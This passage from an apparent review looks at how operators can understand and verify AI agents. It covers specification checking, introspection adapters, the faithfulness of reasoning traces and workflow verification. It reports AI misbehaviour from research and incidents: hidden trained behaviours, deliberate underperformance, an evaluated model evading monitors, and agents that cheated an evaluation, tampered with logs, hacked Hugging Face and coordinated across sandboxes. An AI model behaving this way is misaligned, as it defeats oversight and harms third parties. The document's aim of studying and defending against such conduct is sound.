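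Many researchers assume that formal specifications are easy to understand because every symbol has an exact meaning. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic. Three cited social science in support, and none had tested the claims on anyone other than the authors.

Siu and colleagues used signal temporal logic (STL), which applies "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) to measured quantities over stated periods. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of an opponent, and its specification is

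F[0,30] (at goal) ∧ G[0,20] (distance to opponent > 1)

An agent could satisfy this formula by reaching the goal at step 25 and still run into an opponent at step 22, because the second part stops applying after step 20. This error is easy to miss at a glance. A model checker could correctly prove that the agent satisfies the formula, but the proof wouldn't rule out running into an opponent.

In the experiment, 62 people, some from the general public and others from formal methods research groups, judged specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each of 30 cases, participants decided whether every plan the specification allowed would win (a "valid" specification), whether some allowed plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score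 33%, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half the specifications were valid.

The symbols do not seem to be the main obstacle. Participants saw specifications as formulas, indented English text and decision trees, and the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They preferred the English text, another case of a preference without a matching gain in performance. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, though all of them were short compared with those a real robot would need.

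Participants more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (the correlation was 0.28). But the 13 who knew the field well were highly confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. An operator therefore could not tell from such an expert's confidence whether the expert was right.

People usually recognised valid specifications, but they also usually made the dangerous mistake of accepting ones that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Earlier experiments with simpler questions gave better results. In a university class, students recognised the symbols of another specification language, Z, 89% of the time, but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. People also do better when they only have to judge whether one particular run satisfies a formula, rather than think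 about every run a specification allows.

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve performance by making people show their work. Before calling a specification valid, participants had to draw three permitted runs that won, and before calling it invalid, one permitted run that lost. One group also had software that rejected any run that broke the specification. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would give 50%:

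| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No runs required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Runs required, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Runs required, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant, but with about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The results in the first and last rows are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. Even a gain of 16 points would leave many errors, and Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy at this level unacceptable for most operational uses.

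The runs that participants drew help explain the errors. For invalid specifications, correctly drawn runs tended to go with wrong answers. A person could find three permitted runs that won, as the task required, and call the specification valid even though a fourth permitted run would have lost. This is the same mistake as concluding that an agent never fails after watching it succeed ten times. One participant instead imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught and checked whether the rules would stop it, which is roughly how a model checker searches for a counterexample.

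Software could do part of this. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing examiners runs that only just satisfy the specification. In the example above, the agent in such a run might pass an opponent at a distance of just over one square at step 10, which would not reveal the gap after step 20. A checker can search for the gap only if someone has written down the real aim, and then there is little reason to rely on the faulty specification. Siu and colleagues also propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they cannot agree with all of them.

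### Online workers, games and short sessions

Three of these experiments recruited Mechanical Turk workers, who have little reason to care how well a Pac-Man agent plays. To encourage attention, the researchers paid for correct answers or set quizzes. Madumal and colleagues excluded people who rushed or typed gibberish, and Huber and colleagues excluded those who apparently had not watched the videos. These precautions remove careless participants, but those who remain still differ from pilots. Carelessness also probably doesn't fully explain the poor predictions, since Anderson and colleagues ran their study in a laboratory and still found predictions no better than guessing.

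It is unclear how trained operators would differ. They know which situations matter, so they might notice a danger missing from a summary. They might also predict a sensible agent well without help, so an explanation would add little except when the agent does something strange. Expertise in logic is a poor predictor of how well people check specifications. Hurley and colleagues think people who know the task domain would make better participants, and suggest that lawyers or forensic accountants might be good at checking specifications because they look for loopholes professionally.

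In a game, the researcher knows the right answer and can show everyone the same decision. Anderson and colleagues built their own game for this reason, after earlier work found that viewers of StarCraft noticed different decisions. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people cannot check a simple aim in a grid world, they will probably do worse with an aim such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". The evidence that Siu and colleagues cite suggests that a familiar setting can make reasoning harder, because even trained computer scientists fell back on everyday assumptions when a specification mentioned real-world things.

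The objection about short sessions is stronger. All the participants learned and took the test in a single session, while an operator may work with the same agent for months, and that experience could improve the results considerably. In one older study of formal specifications, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. But none of these tests measured what people remember weeks later, and they allowed far more time than an operator often has. Anderson's participants had eight minutes per decision, whereas the pilot-warning agent can switch sensors after five seconds.

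The problem is worse in practice when invalid specifications are rare. Half of Siu's specifications were valid, but an engineer may know from experience that 95% of those they review are valid. An engineer who approved everything would then be right 95% of the time but catch no invalid specifications. Participants earned money for correct answers and faced no penalty for missing a dangerous specification, so the experiments cannot show whether higher stakes would make people check more carefully.

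For some systems, a more realistic test would not be difficult. Ganeriwala and colleagues trained their agent with a scripted pilot, but they could show their display to real pilots in the same flight simulator and ask them to predict each of the agent's six learned choices. Guessing would get three right on average. A second group of pilots could do the same with a plain grid of those choices. The researchers could then introduce an error that the agent has learned to ignore and measure how long each group takes to notice it while flying.

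## Agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Engineers turn one into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web search or a command line, and running it in a loop. At each step, the model reads its task and the record of earlier actions and results, then writes the next action. Ordinary software carries out that action and adds the result to the record.

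An agent built on a language model acts by writing free text, and a program called a parser works out which action the text means. The agent's state includes the entire record so far, so it rarely meets the same state twice. If each tool call can return ten different results, there are 10²⁰ possible records after 20 calls. There are too many possible actions and states for methods that compare every available action or visit every state. However, an operator can ask a language model to describe itself, which was not possible with the platelet-ordering network.

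### Asking the model about its own behaviour

A model's self-description is a kind of explanation, so researchers can test its fidelity. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to show a behaviour without ever naming it, then asked the models about it. In one example from this work, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that had learned to make risky decisions described its predisposition as "risk-seeking".

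Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with openly available models:

| What the model learned | Example question | Answers that fit the training |
|---|---|---|
| To prefer gambles to safe rewards | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
| To write code with security flaws | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 82% |
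| To get a person to say "ring" without saying it first | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| The same, with "spring" | The same | 68% |

The models did worst in the word game, where they had a hidden goal. Bozoukov and colleagues could produce most of these self-descriptions by adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal activations. This suggests a fairly shallow explanation, in which training gives the model a general tendency towards risk that affects both its choices and how it describes itself. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and the vector from one task produced fitting answers in the other only 10% to 22% of the time. A model may therefore describe its gambling correctly but its code wrongly.

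In all these cases, researchers had deliberately trained in a strong habit. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested ordinary behaviour in 12 models. They measured, for example, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates, and asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates over nine such evaluations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship:

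| What the model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models' self-descriptions contained little specific to each model. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own predictions did, and the other models' average measured behaviour matched it better still (0.53). The self-descriptions were also flattering. When the behaviour was harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, predicted that it would never give in to a user's objection on any subject.

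These results are compatible with those of Betley and colleagues, who asked about one overall tendency. Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a tendency is stronger, which is closer to what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to step in. Their evidence is weakest for agents that use tools, because in those cases the models saw only the start of a long task and had to predict the rest.

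Training can improve self-prediction. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that trained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. When Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training, the gains did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed the behaviour itself, so the model's predictions partly described how it used to behave.

### Training models to report what they learned

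A different approach leaves the model as it is and attaches a component that makes it report its habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built this component as follows:

1. Make hundreds of copies of one model and train each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks.
2. Train one small set of extra weights, the adapter, so that any copy with the adapter attached describes its own behaviour when asked.
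3. Attach the adapter to a copy whose behaviour is unknown, and ask.

AuditBench is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to disclose. In tests on these models, an automated investigator using the adapter found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, so even a success could leave a person with nine wrong guesses to rule out.

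The adapter was better at revealing what a model does than when or why. One test model had learned dozens of habits to exploit the program that scored its answers. It reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but never reported this purpose. Other models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. For seven of nine such models, the adapter revealed at least once that they complied with harmful requests. It never revealed the role of the code, so an operator would not have known what triggered the behaviour.

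It also produces many false reports. When applied to two models that deliberately underperform in tests, it produced claims of such behaviour in 33% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models with other faults. If one model in 20 deliberately underperforms, a single such answer raises the probability that a given model does so from 5% to only about 10%. An auditor would have to ask many times and compare the rate of such answers with that of other models.

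Operators often want to know about side effects that nobody trained in on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 publicly shared model variants and measured whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. They then asked the variants whether they had become safer, riskier or neither. In the hardest test, both the variants and the types of request were new to the adapters:

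| Method | Correct, Qwen3 variants | Correct, Gemma 3 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 22% | 32% |
| Standard adapter | 47% | 44% |
| Improved adapter | 56% | 52% |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 45% | 47% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48% | 51% |

Asking directly did worse than guessing among the three answers. For the Gemma variants, even the improved adapter hardly did better than always giving the same answer, although it did better on a score that weights all three answers equally. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter was not clearly more accurate than the classifier, but they see its advantage as being able to describe a change in words.

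### The written reasoning trace

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a reasoning trace, concerns one particular decision and can influence the answer or action that follows. It may not fully explain why the agent acted, because a model can leave out something that changed its answer.

Researchers test this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a certain option. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's tests of 12 openly available models gave rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

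Hints that flattered the user's opinion appeared in only 53.9% of the relevant traces. Operators can easily give such hints by accident when they say what they expect the agent to find.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Which text the operator reads also matters. In a keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of final answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap further. The count may include traces that mention a hint only to dismiss it, but an operator who reads only the final answers still misses a lot.

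A trace can also mislead even when it names the influence. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that had to stay faithful to a source document but sometimes overrode it. In 65.1% of Claude's traces, the model justified the override, for example by arguing that the source was misinformation. GPT-4o's most common failure was discussing the document's structure without mentioning the override. Claude's traces look responsible, and an operator who hasn't seen the original instruction cannot tell that the model replaced its task.

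Researchers also test whether the answer depends on the trace by cutting the trace short or inserting an error and seeing whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model did not need that part of the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors and links the trace's influence on the answer to the task's difficulty.

An incomplete trace can still be useful. If an agent writes that it is about to delete a log to hide a mistake, the operator has good reason to stop it. The operator learns less from a trace with nothing suspicious in it, and how much they learn depends on how often the model's misbehaviour shows up in its traces.

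OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that misbehaviour is harder to detect from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

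OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better overall, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. If the monitors that raise these flags rely on the trace, part of the drop could come from Astra's lower monitorability. Even a real improvement can leave an operator no safer if misbehaviour also becomes harder to detect. Take a hypothetical model that misbehaves in 2% of tasks, with 80% of these cases visible in its trace. If its successor misbehaves in 1% of tasks but only 60% of cases are visible, the operator still misses misbehaviour in 0.4% of tasks.

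Future models may express less of their reasoning in text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts are worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that can do more processing internally before it produces text. They worry less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until no one can read a model's reasoning steps.

### Reconstructing motives from the record

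Investigators can combine traces with other records after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices working to understand what the agents had been doing.

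According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on the entire evaluation. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. This account explains the motive for the hack, which a list of commands would not have done. The attempted tampering also shows why logs must be stored where the agents cannot change them.

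The reconstruction explains what the agents were trying to achieve, but not how they came to behave this way. The Decoder lists further questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators cannot answer these two questions from the record alone. They would need access to the training data and would have to rerun the agents under changed conditions. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

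### Model checking a language model's choices

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to language models. The tool still builds the chain state by state, but it now gets each action by prompting the language model with a description of the task and the current state, then parsing the reply.

The model must be memoryless, so each prompt leaves out all earlier steps. The researchers also fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. They tested five small models that run on an ordinary computer:

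| Task | Probability that Storm computed | Five language models | Network trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Runs out of fuel | 1 for three models, 0 for two | 0 |
| Frozen lake | Falls into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Stock market | Goes bankrupt | 0.15 for one, 0 for three, one timed out | 0 |

The model Mistral has zero risk on the frozen lake because it never leaves the top row, not because it is skilled. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which is possible on this map only if it answers "up" in every square of that row. The agent slides back and forth along the edge forever, without falling in or reaching the Frisbee. The minimum risk is 18% only for agents that continue until they reach the Frisbee or fall in. A second query, for the probability of reaching the Frisbee, would have shown that Mistral never gets there.

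These proofs apply to the model, prompt and parser together, not to the model alone. In the taxi task, a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid replies while the tool explored just six states. When a reply is invalid, the parser falls back on a default action or reports an error, so part of a "safe" policy may come from the parser. Rewording the prompt could also change the policy, so the engineer would have to check it again. The taxi prompt doesn't mention passengers, so the comparison with a network trained to carry them is not quite fair.

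The results provide little evidence about larger models, and the method would be slower for them. One of the small models took about a second per state in the stock market task. At that rate, COOL-MC's collision grid of 1.77 million states would take about three weeks. The DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake.

Most working agents also keep a record of earlier steps, and adding this record to the state would make the number of states explode.

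### Checking an abstraction or the limits around the model

An engineer can instead check a simplified model of what the agent does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes AgentGuard, a tool that learns an MDP from an agent's behaviour while the agent works and checks it with probabilistic model checking. For example, if a programming agent has tried again after 45 of 50 failed tests and given up after the other 5, the MDP could give trying again a probability of 0.9 and giving up a probability of 0.1. The result is exact for this MDP, but the MDP treats all failed tests alike and leaves out anything the agent hasn't done yet.

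Other researchers translate the agent's plan from ordinary language into a graph of states and check it against temporal properties. The proof covers only the translated plan, so it doesn't guarantee the agent's behaviour if the translation is wrong or the agent departs from the plan. Some use a language model to do the checking, but the survey warns that a model that produces unsafe plans can also justify them when it reviews its own work.

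A third kind of proof is about the software around the model and makes no assumptions about what the model will choose. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts a graph of an agent's workflow from the code that defines it. Each node is a step, such as a call to the language model, a tool or a human review. The checker considers every path through the graph, whatever the model might write. The proofs about the air taxi can similarly cover every alerting policy the agent might learn.

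An agent might draft an email, wait for a person to approve it and then send it. If sending fails, the model corrects the draft and sends it again. The checker would report this path as a violation because nobody reviews the corrected draft. Such checks take less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. *Agentproof* found that dead ends and missing human reviews were common in 18 workflows, though its researchers selected these workflows themselves.

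The graph does not show what happens inside a node. If a tool can run any command, the model could use it to send an email without entering the "send" step. The agent would then break the rule about human review even though the workflow satisfies it. *Agentproof* therefore makes no claim about the content of the model's output.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies workflow specifications in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It argues that temporal logic cannot express properties that depend on data, such as a rule that the amount an agent pays must equal the amount a person approved. Its proofs rest on assumptions, some of which may be about the language model. If a proof assumes that the model always extracts the right amount from an invoice, engineers still have to test whether it does.

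*Lean4Agent* also cites work that verifies rules for single actions and contracts for tool calls, which are similar to the contracts for the air taxi's components. For example, a payment tool could reject every payment above €500. An engineer can prove that no single payment exceeds this limit, regardless of what the model writes, but the agent could still make 20 payments of €500. To limit the total, the tool has to track how much the agent has already spent.

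| What the engineer checks | What the proof is about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to a prompt for each state | The model's choices, with one prompt, parser and seed | Other prompts and seeds, and any use of memory |
| An MDP learned from past behaviour | An abstraction of the model's choices | Behaviour that has not occurred yet |
| A translated plan | An abstraction of what the agent intends to do | Whether the agent follows the plan |
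| A workflow graph | The limits around the model | What the model does within a step |
| A contract for a tool | The limits on each call | Harmful combinations of permitted calls |

Proofs about limits are the most practical for large models because they do not depend on the model. But they hold for the real system only if it enforces those limits. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident ran in separate sandboxes, which are supposed to isolate programs from one another, yet they exchanged messages on a shared board. A workflow graph with no connections between the sandboxes would have yielded a valid proof that the agents could not coordinate. Engineers would have had to test the sandboxes to find the connection missing from the graph.
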